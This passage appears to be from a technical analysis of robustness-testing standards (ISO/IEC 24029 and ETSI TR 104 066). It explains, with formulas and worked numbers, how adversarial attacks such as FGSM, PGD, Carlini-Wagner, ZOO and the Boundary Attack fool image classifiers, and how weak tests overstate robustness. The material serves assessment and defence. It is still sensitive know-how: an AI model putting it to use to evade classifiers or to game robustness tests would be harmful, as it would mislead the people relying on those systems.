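The adaptive attack belongs partly to two classes, because an expert has to study the defence and work out how to beat it, but the finished attack is a program that anyone can run again. Even attacks improvised by hand don't fully fit the empirical class. ISO/IEC explains that empirical results are not necessarily reproducible because they include subjective assessment. Another team of experts might well find different adversarial examples, or none. But once someone has found an altered picture that a fixed classifier gets wrong, the error is easy to reproduce.

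Statistical methods also involve judgement. ISO/IEC acknowledges that there is no general way to assess whether a dataset is relevant, and that people often have to decide. It presents the split between statistical and empirical methods as its own choice and says that using both is usually necessary.

An organisation could follow that advice without running any attacks. It could measure accuracy on noisy images, which is a statistical method, and then run a field trial, which is an empirical one. It could truthfully report that it had combined methods from both classes, and a customer used to the machine learning sense of "empirical" might wrongly assume that this included attacks.

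A heading in the formal clause refers to using optimisation techniques to prove a "maximum stable space property", which concerns the region around an input where the output does not change. This heading could also be misread as covering PGD, which is an optimisation technique but looks for counterexamples. If PGD finds a counterexample within a given distance of the input, the stable region does not extend that far, but failing to find one does not prove that the region does.

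### Where adversarial examples appear

The preview mentions adversarial examples by name twice, both times in clause 4. The first mention comes right after the six steps. ISO/IEC TR 24029-1 says that systems relying heavily on neural networks "bear built-in malfunctions", which researchers have demonstrated by feeding adversarial examples to object recognition systems. It adds that these errors are "not simple to 'fix'" and that the known countermeasures work only to a certain degree. This was a fair account in 2021 and still is for image classifiers.

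For the demonstration, the report cites the FGSM paper by Goodfellow and colleagues, who attributed adversarial examples to the largely linear behaviour of neural networks. The report's introduction attributes the unexpected behaviour of neural networks to their "non-linear nature". That passage is not about adversarial examples, but a reader could easily apply it to them and accept the explanation that Goodfellow and colleagues rejected.

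The passage ends with the claim that if a test detects such an error, the system is "able to signal a problem when an associated input pattern is encountered". This is too optimistic if "pattern" means only the examples that the tester found. Suppose the three-input classifier from earlier raises an alarm for (0.4, 0.3, 0.3), the adversarial example from the FGSM attack. An attacker can avoid the alarm by submitting (0.41, 0.3, 0.3), which scores −0.04 and also flips the decision. If "pattern" means something broader, the system needs a detector that recognises altered inputs in general. That detector is itself a defence, so testers would have to attack it as well.

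The second mention is in a list of data-sourcing issues that can affect robustness. The list includes "adversarial and other examples that explore hypothetic domain extremes", as well as scale, diversity and the choice between real and synthetic data. ISO/IEC TR 24029-1 states that it does not cover data sourcing in detail.

"Extremes" is a poor description of most adversarial examples. A picture with every pixel changed by at most 8/255 is very close to an ordinary picture, which is why people found the errors so surprising. The term better fits outliers and rare weather.

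Treating adversarial examples as a data-sourcing issue also obscures the fact that an attack searches for inputs that fool the particular model under test. Examples made for other models usually do less damage, as they did to the CIFAR10 network of Mądry and colleagues, so a tester who collected examples once and worked only from that file could miss much of the model's vulnerability.

Annex A (pages 20 to 24), on data perturbation, probably has more on attacks. Bibliography entries 54 to 87 in ГОСТ Р seem to belong to it. The first is a 2013 paper on adversarial examples by Szegedy and colleagues. Thirteen consecutive entries then deal with camera shake, sensor noise, atmospheric turbulence and other sources of image distortion, which can all occur without an attacker. The last 17 are almost all about attacks on voice and audio systems, such as commands hidden in songs or played at frequencies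 people cannot hear.

So the annex probably covers both natural and deliberate changes to inputs, with attacks mostly in the part on sound. The bibliography does not show whether the annex explains how to run an attack or only mentions attacks as a source of altered data. Its 100 entries include neither the paper by Mądry and colleagues on PGD nor the one by Athalye and colleagues on obfuscated gradients, although both came out at least three years before the report. The report therefore seems unlikely to give detailed advice on adaptive attacks, though only the full text could confirm this.

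### Comparing a reference set with a changed set

The report's main statistical technique is the contrastive measure. The assessor measures performance on a reference dataset, then on one or more datasets that represent changed circumstances. ISO/IEC writes that "the system is deemed robust" if the performance drop is "sufficiently low".

Suppose the road-sign classifier gets 92% of ordinary pictures right, 89% of foggy ones and 55% of pictures altered by PGD. The performance drop is 3 percentage points for fog and 37 for the attack. ISO/IEC does not suggest how large a drop is acceptable, and says that different organisations and situations call for different goals and metrics.

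An attack-based test can use this measure, with the attacked pictures as the changed dataset, but three difficulties arise.

ISO/IEC TR 24029-1 calls for datasets "representative of the targeted changes of circumstances". Attacked images represent what a particular attacker might submit, not ordinary conditions, so an average of the 37-point drop under PGD and the 3-point drop in fog would have no clear meaning.

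When the change is an attack, the changed dataset also depends on the model. A tester can give two models the same foggy pictures, but PGD has to generate separate pictures for each model, so the tester has to keep the attack's settings constant instead. If a developer retrains a model and tests it on adversarial examples made for the old version, the drop in performance may shrink even though a new attack would succeed as often as before.

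Finally, the size of a performance drop does not show how accurate a model is or how many of its outputs changed. A model whose accuracy falls from 60% to 58% has a smaller drop than one that falls from 95% to 85%, but the second model is right far more often in both conditions. New errors and corrections can also cancel out. Suppose a model gets 90 of 100 pictures right, and noise then makes it wrong on 10 of those and right on the 10 it previously missed. Accuracy is still 90%, so the drop is zero, although the noise changed the output for 20 pictures. Counting only the pictures the model gets right both times, as testers normally do in an attack test, gives 80%.

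ISO/IEC allows for this by separating robustness from stability, the extent to which the output changes when the input varies. A system can be robust but unstable, as in the noise example, or stable but not robust. If someone repaints a stop sign as a speed limit sign and the classifier still outputs "stop", its output is stable and wrong. ISO/IEC nevertheless calls stability a strong indicator of robustness because it makes outcomes more predictable.

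The statistical clause lists many performance measures, from accuracy to the Matthews correlation coefficient, which accounts for classes of unequal size. A tester can calculate any of them before and after an attack. A confusion matrix, which counts how often the model mistakes each class for each of the others, is especially useful because it would show whether an attack turns stop signs into speed limit signs or only confuses two similar speed limits. ISO/IEC also notes that an assessment can cover different settings of a trained model, such as reduced numerical precision. This matters for attack testing because an adversarial example that works on the full-precision version may fail on the compressed version that customers receive, and vice versa.

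### How much a result proves

ISO/IEC calls these methods "partial indicators", each covering one aspect of robustness, and says that assessors need to combine them. It expects that tests will rarely vary the inputs enough "to provide any guarantees on system performance". Mathematical approaches are also limited, because they usually require approximations to handle a neural network's many inputs and parameters.

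ISO/IEC's conclusion about testing also holds for attack-based tests, but its reason, that there are far more possible inputs than anyone can try, fits ordinary testing better. An attack does not try to cover all inputs, and when it fails, the doubt is whether it searched well enough.

The contrastive measure is hard to reconcile with this caution. A single comparison gives one partial indicator, yet the system is "deemed robust" if the drop in performance is small enough. The phrase most sensibly means that the system has met one stated goal on one dataset. Quoting only the sentence about the performance drop could make the report seem to support a much stronger claim.

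### What an assessor can take from it

The report is most useful for organising an assessment. It gives assessors a common vocabulary, a reason to agree on metrics before testing, and a model for a written protocol. Its statements about partial indicators and guarantees are also worth quoting to a supplier who presents one good test result as proof of robustness.

The preview gives almost no guidance on the attack itself. Clauses 4 and 5 do not recommend an attack, discuss threat models or explain how to choose ε. Even if Annex A describes some attacks, an assessor who needs to know whether a supplier's attack was strong enough will have to look elsewhere. Because TR 24029-1 is a technical report, a supplier cannot meaningfully claim that its system conforms to it.

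ISO/IEC TR 24029-1 also fits language models poorly. Its metrics are for classification and interpolation, which here means predicting a numerical value, and it excludes measures for tasks such as machine translation. An assessor could still follow the six steps to test a chatbot for jailbreaks, but would need their own definition of success.

In mid-2026, ISO's catalogue showed no revision of TR 24029-1, only the published first edition. Filip (2024), in *WG 3 Convenor Closing Report*, also listed no revision among the projects of SC 42's working group on trustworthiness. The group has extended the series instead. Part 2, published in 2023, covers formal methods, and Part 3, which ISO/IEC lists as a draft, covers statistical methods. Filip's list included preliminary work on a Part 5, about applying the methodology to other kinds of AI algorithm, but no part on empirical methods. Filip also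 named the robustness of AI beyond neural networks as an outstanding topic.

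## How the draft ISO/IEC 24029-3 measures adversarial robustness

ISO/IEC 24029-3 is being developed as a full International Standard. Once it is published, a company could claim to conform to it, which nobody can meaningfully do with TR 24029-1. It covers statistical methods, which include a PGD test with fixed settings. The draft dated 8 December 2025 (ISO, 2025) requires assessors to set a threshold before they test and to consider a system robust if its result is below that threshold. But the draft's passage on measuring adversarial robustness is only two sentences long and leaves almost every choice about the attack to the tester.

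### Status of the draft

Work on the standard began in August 2023, according to *ISO/IEC DIS 24029-3*, the project page of the German standards body, DIN. By December 2025 the text was a Draft International Standard (DIS), the version on which ISO's national members comment and vote. The Greek standards body, ELOT, took comments from 2 February to 27 March 2026, according to its *ISO/IEC DIS 24029-3* (2026). The catalogue entry of the Serbian standards body, ISS, also titled *ISO/IEC DIS 24029-3*, gives 28 April as the end of the enquiry.

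According to ISO (2026), a DIS needs the approval of at least 75% of the members voting, and a confirmation vote on a final draft normally follows. In late June 2026 ISO still listed 24029-3 at the close-of-voting stage, and it was not among the final drafts that ISO sent to members in July. The latest firm evidence therefore shows that it was still a draft. ISO may since have issued a final draft or the standard itself, possibly with changes, so its status in December 2026 is uncertain. According to its cover, the December 2025 text can change without notice, and nobody may refer to it as an International Standard.

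### What an organisation has to document

The draft covers an AI system from its first plans to its retirement. At the start, the organisation has to specify its robustness objectives and the metrics for measuring them, and document the intended domain of use, the range of inputs the system is meant to handle. For the road-sign classifier, the domain might be photographs of European signs taken by a car's front camera, by day or night, from up to 50 metres away.

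The organisation then has to state whether it is assessing in-domain or out-of-distribution robustness. In-domain robustness concerns unusual conditions within the intended range, such as fog. Out-of-distribution robustness concerns inputs from outside that range, or a different mix of inputs from the one expected. ISO gives the example of a speech recogniser for German as spoken in Germany, where background noise tests in-domain robustness and Austrian speakers test out-of-distribution robustness.

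The draft also recommends a formal description of each perturbation's type, variability and intensity, with a justification. For an attack, the distance measure and ε clearly belong in this description. But the draft uses "should" here, so a tester can leave out ε without breaking a requirement.

A later, stricter clause on acquiring data requires the organisation to document and justify how it obtained its test data, including "any tool, algorithm or other automated process" used to generate or transform them. PGD is an algorithm that transforms data, so on a natural reading the tester must at least name it. ISO does not specify whether the documentation must also give the number of steps and restarts.

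During verification and validation, the assessor has to measure the effect of each perturbation separately where possible, and then test meaningful combinations. This requirement is useful for attack testing because a classifier may cope with fog and with a small attack on a clear picture, yet fail when someone attacks a foggy picture, since the fog has already brought the classifier closer to an error.

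After deployment, the organisation has to keep collecting representative data and checking them against the same thresholds. If it later re-evaluates the system, it has to reproduce the original verification and validation. Repeating the same test makes sense for fog, where the aim is to see whether performance has changed, but it is not enough for attacks. Repeating the original test on k-Winners-Take-All would presumably have produced the same high score, even after AutoAttack had exposed the model's weakness.

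### Three rules for calling a system robust

ISO sets out three rules that lead to a verdict:

- **Performance drop.** The system is robust if its performance drop from expected to unexpected conditions is below the threshold.
- **Failure rate.** The assessor designs a test for a particular perturbation, such as swapping neighbouring letters in a sentence, and counts the percentage of test cases that fail. The system is robust if this percentage is below the threshold.
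- **Probability of violation.** The assessor estimates how likely a change drawn at random is to violate the robustness property. The system is robust if this probability is below a critical level.

In each case the assessor must choose the threshold beforehand, based on the task, the domain, the context and existing good practice. This improves on TR 24029-1, whose only criterion is a "sufficiently low" drop. Once the threshold is on record, a supplier cannot see a 37-point drop and then set the limit at 40.

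The rule has a gap, because an organisation that sets no threshold at the planning stage may set one during development, "considering a baseline performance evaluation". If this baseline includes an attack on an early version of the model, the developer can choose a threshold that the model will probably meet. The organisation still has to justify its choice in the documentation, where a careful reader might notice that the justification came after the result.

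The first two rules also compare a single measured number with the threshold, without accounting for chance. Suppose the threshold for the failure rate is 10%, and 8 of 100 test cases fail. The system passes, although a 95% interval for the true failure rate runs from about 4% to 15%. A cautious assessor could require the upper end of the interval to be below the threshold, but the draft does not require this.

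Under each rule, the system "shall be considered robust along that property" if the result is below the threshold. The phrase "along that property" limits the claim, but because of the word "shall", an assessor who follows the standard must give this verdict even if the test was weak.

The draft ISO/IEC 24029-3 says assessors should use two other families of methods only to compare models, not as an absolute assessment of one model. It places no such restriction on attack results. One family measures the curvature of a network's outputs. The other includes a technique that uses extreme value theory to estimate a lower bound on the smallest change that would alter a decision.

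### Two sentences on adversarial robustness

ISO defines adversarial robustness as the ability to keep giving correct outputs for adversarial examples, and places it within in-domain robustness. The draft describes a domain by attributes such as lighting or weather. Changing each pixel by up to 8/255 leaves these attributes unchanged, so a picture altered by PGD can still be in-domain even though no camera would produce it. The classification is also useful in practice because a supplier cannot easily dismiss adversarial examples as outside the system's intended use.

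The draft does not require organisations to run attacks. Each organisation decides which unusual circumstances within the domain to assess, but it must identify, document and evaluate risks to robustness. A supplier of face recognition for border control would therefore struggle to justify leaving attacks out, while a supplier of wind-speed forecasting software might reasonably omit them.

The draft gives its instructions for measurement in a short passage, "Measuring adversarial robustness", just before the bibliography. According to this passage, an assessor can compute the misclassification rate for inputs under a fixed maximum perturbation. The methods it lists for creating the perturbation are FGSM, PGD and "Mechanistic Interpretability techniques of trace variation analysis, etc".

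The third item is hard to interpret. Mechanistic interpretability is research into how the internal parts of a network produce its outputs, whereas FGSM and PGD are procedures for altering inputs. Such research can help an attacker, for example by identifying an internal feature that a change to the input should suppress, but it is not itself an attack procedure. "Trace variation analysis" is not an established name for an attack. ISO may mean comparing the network's internal activity on original and altered inputs, which still requires another method to produce the altered ones. The draft gives neither a definition nor a reference, and its 18-entry bibliography omits the papers that introduced FGSM and PGD.

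Both sentences use "can", so neither is a requirement. "Fixed maximum" means that the tester should hold ε constant, but the passage doesn't specify its value or the distance measure. It also doesn't mention the number of steps, random restarts, the attacker's knowledge or whether the tester should adapt the attack to a defence. Because it relies on a misclassification rate, it applies only to classifiers, although the draft covers neural networks for any task.

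The passage has no threshold rule of its own, and the draft does not settle whether the performance-drop rule or the failure-rate rule applies. The clause on performance drops gives adversarial testing as an example, which seems to favor the first rule, but its threshold applies to the difference between in-domain and out-of-domain performance, and ISO has classed adversarial robustness as in-domain. The failure-rate rule avoids this conflict because ISO recommends it for in-domain properties. It also works well with pairs of original and altered inputs, which an attack produces automatically.

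### One model, one budget, two verdicts

Figures that Mądry and colleagues published in 2017 show how much this leaves open. The best current models do much better at the same budget, but the figures are a clear illustration because they come from one network that the same researchers attacked in several ways.

The network classified CIFAR10 images and was trained on adversarial examples generated with PGD. The perturbation budget was ε = 8/255 in the L∞ norm. Suppose that before testing, an assessor had set and justified a maximum performance drop of 35 percentage points, a threshold invented for this example.

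| Attack | Gradients taken from | Accuracy | Performance drop | Threshold of 35 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 87.3% | – | – |
| FGSM | A separately trained copy | 67.0% | 20.3 points | Met |
| PGD, 7 steps | A separately trained copy | 64.2% | 23.1 points | Met |
| FGSM | The network itself | 56.1% | 31.2 points | Met |
| PGD, 7 steps | The network itself | 50.0% | 37.3 points | Missed |
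| PGD, 20 steps | The network itself | 45.8% | 41.5 points | Missed |

An assessor who ran FGSM would have to consider the network robust. A second assessor who ran PGD on the network itself, with the same images, budget and threshold, would find that it failed. The draft names both methods. The difference is too large to be explained by chance, because CIFAR10 has 10,000 test images, which gives each accuracy figure a standard error of only about half a percentage point.

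Naming PGD in the test plan would not always be enough to determine whether the network passes. With a threshold of 40 points, the network passes after seven steps of PGD and fails after twenty. Specifying the attacker's knowledge would not be enough either, since FGSM and PGD give different results even when both use the network's own gradients.

The choice of metric can also change the verdict. Under FGSM, performance drops by 31.2 points, but the misclassification rate, which the adversarial passage mentions, is 43.9% because it includes the 12.7% of pictures that the network got wrong without any attack. If the assessor attacks only the pictures that the network originally got right, and FGSM corrected none of the original errors, the failure rate is 31.2 / 87.3, or 35.7%. With a limit of 35, the network passes on the first measure and fails on the other two, although all three come from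 the same FGSM run.

Mądry and colleagues also trained a network of the same architecture on FGSM examples instead of PGD ones. It classified 90.3% of unaltered pictures correctly and 95.1% of pictures altered by FGSM. That performance drop of minus 4.8 points would meet any sensible threshold, but the network's accuracy on pictures altered by PGD was 0.0%.

They attribute this to overfitting, because FGSM produces such a narrow set of changes that the network can learn to handle only those. FGSM also uses the correct label to calculate each change, so an altered picture can contain a hint of that label. A developer could get such a result without intending to cheat, by training on one of the attacks in the draft and then testing with the same attack.

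Using attack results only to compare models, as ISO does with curvature, would not have solved this problem. The network trained on FGSM scores far higher than the one trained on PGD when both are attacked with FGSM (95.1% against 56.1%), but far lower when both are attacked with 20-step PGD (0.0% against 45.8%).

### Why random sampling is not proof either

ISO acknowledges a limit of this kind in a different clause, where it describes the methods behind the third rule as "not sound". These methods, which it calls statistical reliability engineering, estimate how often changes to an input cause an error. A sound method never declares a property true when it is false. Formal methods can be sound, though they may be unable to reach an answer for every property. ISO (2023) makes the same distinction in Part 2 of the series, where it explains that statistical analysis can demonstrate robustness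 but that proving it requires formal analysis.

For the three-input classifier from earlier, for example, an L∞ budget of 0.1 means the allowed changes to the input (0.5, 0.2, 0.4) form a cube. The changes that flip the decision fill a pyramid in one corner, which takes up 1/384 of the cube's volume, or about 0.26%. An assessor who tries 100 random changes has a 77% chance of seeing no error, whereas FGSM reaches that corner in one step.

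More samples would help the assessor find an error, and the draft cites methods that search for rare errors more efficiently. One of these, multi-level splitting, repeatedly keeps the samples closest to an error and explores around them. It then multiplies together the proportion of samples kept at each stage to estimate the very small probability of an error.

But even a perfect estimate would not rule out an attack. If the critical probability is 1%, the classifier passes with a true probability of 0.26%, so the assessor has to consider it robust, although an attacker can flip the decision every time. The probability measures how common harmful changes are when nobody is looking for them, so it is useful for assessing sensor noise but much less useful for assessing attackers, who search for such changes.

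The same clause includes a weaker indicator, Shannon entropy, which is low when a model puts nearly all its probability on one answer. ISO suggests that lower entropy across predictions indicates greater robustness. This is an unsafe assumption for attacks, because multiplying a model's scores by 1,000 pushes entropy close to zero without changing any decision. The same scaling can make PGD miss successful attacks, so an assessor who combined the two methods could get two reassuring results from a change that added no robustness.

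ISO describes only sampling-based methods as "not sound", but the description applies equally to FGSM and PGD. Someone who reads only the passage on adversarial robustness would not learn that these two attacks are not sound.

### Flexibility or defect?

There are good reasons to leave attack settings out of a standard like this one. It must cover images, speech, text and sensor readings, and no single distance or budget suits them all. Attacks also improve faster than standards. If ISO had required 20-step PGD when the project began in 2023, the requirement would already have been behind best practice. Developers can also optimise against a fixed procedure, as the developers of the defences with dummy outputs did with AutoAttack. The draft instead makes each organisation justify its own plan. This works reasonably well for everyday perturbations, because an engineer who knows the roads where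 a car will drive can judge the right density of fog better than an international committee can.

Attacks differ from fog because their strength depends on the tester's effort as well as on ε. Two assessors who simulate the same fog on the same pictures should get nearly the same result, but if they attack the same pictures with the same ε, one may find twice as many errors as the other. The developer often chooses the attack and has an interest in a good result. The draft requires the organisation to justify its threshold, but does not explicitly require it to show that its attack was strong enough. The threshold must also be set before the assessment, but the draft sets no such condition for the attack and does not clearly stop a tester from running several attacks and reporting the mildest.

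The draft can reasonably leave these values open, but its failure to require testers to state and justify them is a defect. ISO could fix this without setting any values, by adding a few "shall" sentences that require the test plan to give the distance measure, ε, the attack, its number of steps and restarts, and what the attacker knows. The plan would also have to explain why the attack suits the model and any defence it has. If the tester ran several attacks, an input would count as correct only if the model's output stayed correct under all of them.

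The verdict should also change to name the attack and its settings along with the result, for example "performance fell by less than 35 points under 20-step PGD with a budget of 8/255". Until ISO changes the text, a customer can ask for a statement like this in a contract and reject the word "robust" without it.

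## The attack methods that ETSI lists

ETSI's 2024 technical report on the security testing of AI, TR 104 066, offers testers far more attacks to choose from than the ISO/IEC texts do. It describes 19, and its overview table also lists attacks through a surrogate (stand-in) model. The draft ISO/IEC 24029-3 names two established attacks, FGSM and PGD. But several of ETSI's ratings conflict with its own descriptions or with the papers it cites, and ETSI gives little advice on which attacks to run together.

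The same clause, which is otherwise about attacks, also covers three techniques from ordinary software testing. Coverage-guided fuzzing randomly changes inputs and favours those that put the network into new internal states. Metamorphic testing relies on known relations between outputs, such as sin x = sin(x + 2π). Differential testing looks for inputs on which two systems disagree.

### How ETSI sorts and grades the attacks

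ETSI first divides attacks by what the attacker knows. Full-knowledge attacks either follow the gradient or are what ETSI calls "gradient-free". In a zero-knowledge attack, the attacker trains a surrogate model and attacks that, estimates the gradient from queries, or searches without any gradient.

ETSI then grades each attack for computational efficiency, query efficiency and quality of examples. A high grade for efficiency means that the attack is cheap. Quality refers to distance, so an attack gets a higher grade if its altered inputs stay closer to the originals. These are the grades for 12 of the 20 entries:

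| Attack | Knowledge | Search method | Computational efficiency | Query efficiency | Quality of examples | Target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | Full | Gradient | High | High | Low | Targeted |
| PGD | Full | Gradient | Low | High | Medium | Targeted |
| Carlini-Wagner | Full | Gradient | Low | Low | Very high | Targeted |
| DeepFool | Full | Gradient | High | Low | High | Untargeted |
| Fast Adaptive Boundary (FAB) | Full | Gradient | High | Medium | Very high | Untargeted |
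| Spatial transformation | Full | "Gradient-free" | Low | Low | High | Targeted |
| Surrogate model | Zero | Stand-in model | Low | Low | Depends on the attack used | Targeted |
| ZOO | Zero | Estimated gradient | Low | Medium | High | Targeted |
| Boundary Attack | Zero | Search | Low | Low | Medium | Untargeted |
| Square Attack | Zero | Search | Medium | Low | Medium | Untargeted |
| GenAttack | Zero | Search | Medium | Low | Medium | Targeted |
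| Universal perturbations | Zero | Search | Low | Low | High | Untargeted |

ETSI sets no thresholds for these grades and does not name the models, datasets or hardware behind them, so nobody can reproduce the grades. The last column is unreliable too. For example, ETSI lists FGSM as targeted, but its text gives formulas for both the targeted and untargeted versions.

The "zero knowledge" label also covers attackers who see different outputs from the model. ZOO and Square Attack need the model's score for each class, while the Boundary Attack needs only the predicted class. *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Brendel, Rauber and Bethge, 2017) treats these as separate categories because real products rarely reveal their scores. A threat model for the road-sign classifier should therefore specify which outputs the attacker can see.

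### Finding the smallest change: DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner

With FGSM and PGD, the tester sets a maximum perturbation size ε and looks for a change to the input within that limit that causes an error. DeepFool and the Carlini-Wagner attack instead look for the smallest change that causes an error.

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, began with a linear classifier, whose score is f(x) = w·x + b, where w holds the weights. The decision changes where the score is zero, and these points form a flat surface. The shortest route to it is a straight line at right angles to the surface:

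r = −( f(x) / ‖w‖₂² ) · w

Here r is the change to the input and ‖w‖₂² is the sum of the squared weights. For the three-input classifier from earlier, with weights (1, −2, 0.5) and a score of 0.3, that sum is 5.25. The change is about (−0.057, 0.114, −0.029), which moves the input from (0.5, 0.2, 0.4) to (0.443, 0.314, 0.371), where the score is zero. DeepFool then multiplies the change by 1.02 to make sure the input crosses the boundary.

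The L2 distance to the boundary is 0.131. FGSM has to change every input by 0.086 to reach it, an L2 distance of 0.148, so DeepFool's example is closer to the original by this measure. But DeepFool changes the second input by 0.114, more than FGSM changes any input, so FGSM's example is closer by L∞ distance. ETSI gives each attack a single quality grade, although which attack ranks higher can depend on the distance measure the tester uses.

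The boundary of a deep network is curved, so DeepFool works in rounds:

1. Use the gradient to approximate the network by a linear classifier at the current point.
2. For each wrong class k, estimate the distance to its boundary as |f_k(x) − f_y(x)| / ‖∇f_k(x) − ∇f_y(x)‖₂, where y is the original class.
3. Step to the nearest of these boundaries.
4. Stop if the network's answer has changed. Otherwise, start again from the new point.

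On a small CIFAR10 network, DeepFool changed images by an average of 3.0% of the length of the image vector, compared with 13% for FGSM. DeepFool took 220 milliseconds per image and FGSM took 50. L-BFGS, the oldest attack in ETSI's catalogue, took more than seven seconds and changed images by 3.9%. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues measured all three by L2 distance, which puts FGSM at a disadvantage because it was designed for L∞. ETSI correctly notes that DeepFool may not find the smallest possible change.

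Carlini and Wagner put distance and success into a single quantity. Their L2 attack looks for the change δ that minimises

‖δ‖₂² + c · f(x + δ)

where f(x′) = max( highest Zᵢ(x′) for i ≠ t − Z_t(x′), 0 )

Zᵢ is the network's raw score for class i, before it turns the scores into probabilities, and t is the target class. The function f is positive while any other class has a higher score than the target, and zero otherwise. The constant c sets the weight of success relative to distance.

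The three-input classifier shows why c matters. If the target is "negative", f equals the score whenever the score is above zero. With c = 0.1, the minimum lies at an L2 distance of 0.115, where the score is still 0.0375, so the attack fails. Once c exceeds about 0.114, the minimum lies on the boundary, at the same point that DeepFool found. On a neural network, if c is too large, the search moves quickly towards the wrong answer and gives little weight to distance. When Carlini and Wagner compared versions of the attack, they therefore tried 20 values of c per picture, with 10,000 gradient steps for each. This helps explain ETSI's low grade for computation.

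They added two refinements for images. The attack writes each pixel as ½(tanh(u) + 1) and searches over u, instead of clipping pixels that leave the permitted range. This value is always between 0 and 1, so the search never reaches a cutoff where the gradient disappears. The attack also rounds each pixel to one of the 256 brightness levels of an image file before counting a success. Rounding can undo very small changes, and when it does, a further search adjusts one pixel at a time.

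### Why a 100% success rate means little

ETSI states that the Carlini-Wagner attack has no upper bound on the perturbation and "hence, it always succeeds in finding an adversarial example". The conclusion doesn't follow, because a search without a bound can still get stuck. Carlini and Wagner tested seven versions of the function f on handwritten digits, all without a bound on the perturbation. With the tanh formula, three of them succeeded in only 17% to 24% of cases when the target was the hardest wrong class to reach.

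The recommended version succeeded 100% of the time, with an average L2 distance of 1.94 for the easiest target class and 6.03 for the hardest. The success rate doesn't reflect this difference in the size of the changes, so the useful result of an attack like this is the distance it finds.

A tester can convert the distances into robust accuracy. Suppose the attack finds errors for five correctly classified pictures at L2 distances of 0.4, 0.7, 0.9, 1.3 and 2.0, a success rate of 100%. Within a budget of 0.5, the attack fails on four of the five pictures, so robust accuracy is 80%. Within a budget of 1.0, it fails on only two, so robust accuracy is 40%. Both figures are upper bounds. If a supplier reports that Carlini-Wagner succeeded on only 30% of pictures, a customer should ask whether the tester applied a distance limit or the search simply failed.

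### Moving pixels instead of recolouring them

Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2018), in *Spatially Transformed Adversarial Examples*, left the colours alone and slightly bent the picture. Each pixel i of the new picture takes its colour from a point (uᵢ, vᵢ) in the original, a short distance (Δuᵢ, Δvᵢ) from its own position. That point usually falls between pixels, so the attack averages the four pixels around it and gives the closest ones the most weight:

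x′ᵢ = Σ_q x_q · (1 − |uᵢ − u_q|) · (1 − |vᵢ − v_q|)

The sum runs over the four surrounding pixels q. If the point lies a quarter of the way from a black pixel (0) to a white one (1), the new value is 0.25, a change of about 64 brightness steps. That is eight times the usual L∞ budget of 8/255, although the edge has moved by only a quarter of a pixel. A tester who uses only an L∞ budget would rule out a change that most people would never notice.

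The attack minimises L_adv + τ · L_flow. The first term is nearly the same as Carlini and Wagner's f, and the second keeps the distortion smooth:

L_flow = Σ_p Σ_q √( (Δu_p − Δu_q)² + (Δv_p − Δv_q)² )

Here q runs over the neighbours of each pixel p. ETSI says that this term minimises the transformation, but the term only penalises differences in how neighbouring pixels move. Shifting the whole picture sideways adds no penalty, while stretching one corner does. With τ = 0.05, Xiao and colleagues got two undefended CIFAR10 networks to output a chosen wrong class in about 99% of attempts.

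ETSI wrongly labels the spatial attack "gradient-free". Xiao and colleagues assumed full access to the model, chose a form of averaging that lets the gradient pass through, and minimised the sum with L-BFGS, a solver that uses gradients. ETSI lists another attack that uses L-BFGS first among its gradient-based attacks. A tester who suspects that a defence obfuscates its gradients might choose the spatial attack because of its label, but it could fail for the same reason as PGD.

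Anyone programming the attack from ETSI's formula should also check the sign of κ. Carlini and Wagner's full formula has −κ in place of the 0 in f, which makes the attack continue until the target class leads by κ. Xiao and colleagues print κ without the minus sign, and ETSI repeats this. The omission makes no difference at κ = 0, the value Xiao and colleagues used, but with a positive κ the attack would stop while the target class was still behind.

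### Estimating the gradient from queries

ZOO, short for zeroth-order optimisation, brings the Carlini-Wagner approach to attackers who can see only the model's scores. In the method that *ZOO* (2017) introduced, the attacker probes one input at a time, as in the earlier example with the three-input classifier, but moves it both up and down by a tiny amount h:

ĝᵢ = [ f(x + h·eᵢ) − f(x − h·eᵢ) ] / 2h

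Here f is the quantity the attacker wants to lower, and eᵢ means that only input i changes.

Inception-v3, an image classifier, has 268,203 inputs, so at two queries per input, one full gradient takes 536,406 queries. ZOO instead estimates the gradient for 128 randomly chosen inputs at a time and updates only those. For large pictures, it also searches for a coarse pattern of 32 by 32 pixels and enlarges it to full size. In a test, it fooled Inception-v3 on 88.9% of 150 pictures, with a limit of 1,500 rounds, or 384,000 queries, per picture. Each attack took about 20 minutes.

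ETSI describes the quality of ZOO's examples as comparable to that of Carlini-Wagner's. This was true on CIFAR10, where the average L2 distance in untargeted attacks was 0.200 for ZOO and 0.180 for Carlini-Wagner. On Inception-v3, ZOO's distance was about three times as large (1.20 against 0.37), though *ZOO* notes that more rounds could reduce it. The quality of an attack's examples therefore depends partly on how long the tester runs it, and a fixed grade cannot reflect this.

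The same experiments show that a model can resist most surrogate attacks and still be vulnerable. In targeted attacks on CIFAR10, ZOO succeeded about 97% of the time, while attacks built on a surrogate and transferred to the real model succeeded at most 11.5% of the time, even though the two models had the same architecture. A supplier's report that surrogate attacks mostly failed is therefore weak evidence of robustness.

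### Using only the final answer

The Boundary Attack of Brendel and colleagues works in the opposite direction from most attacks. It starts with an input that the model already gets wrong and moves it towards the original picture. In an untargeted attack, the starting point is random noise. In a targeted attack, it is any picture from the target class. Each round then has three steps:

1. Take a small random step sideways, keeping the same distance from the original picture.
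2. If the model's answer is still wrong, take a small step towards the original.
3. Keep the new picture if the answer is still wrong. Otherwise, return to the previous one.

The attack adjusts its step sizes as it runs. If far fewer than half of the sideways steps keep the model's answer wrong, it shortens them. It stops when it can hardly move any closer to the original input.

The attack uses only the model's final answer, so a flat or misleading gradient does not affect it. For example, it would work on the version of the three-input classifier that rounds its inputs. Brendel and colleagues also used it against two commercial services that recognise brands and celebrities.

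ETSI grades the quality of the Boundary Attack's examples as medium, two grades below Carlini-Wagner. Brendel and colleagues compared the two attacks on five networks, and the Boundary Attack found examples closer to the original images on four of them. On one ImageNet network, its median squared distance was less than half that of Carlini-Wagner. They left Carlini-Wagner at its default settings, so tuning it might have improved its results, but the comparison doesn't support grading the Boundary Attack two grades lower. ETSI also lists the Boundary Attack as untargeted only, although the original paper tests targeted attacks too.

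The drawback is the number of queries, which later research has tried to reduce. *ADBA* (2024) describes an attack that avoids measuring the exact distance to the boundary in every direction. If a change of a given size fools the model in one direction but not in another, the attacker already knows which direction is better.

### Random squares

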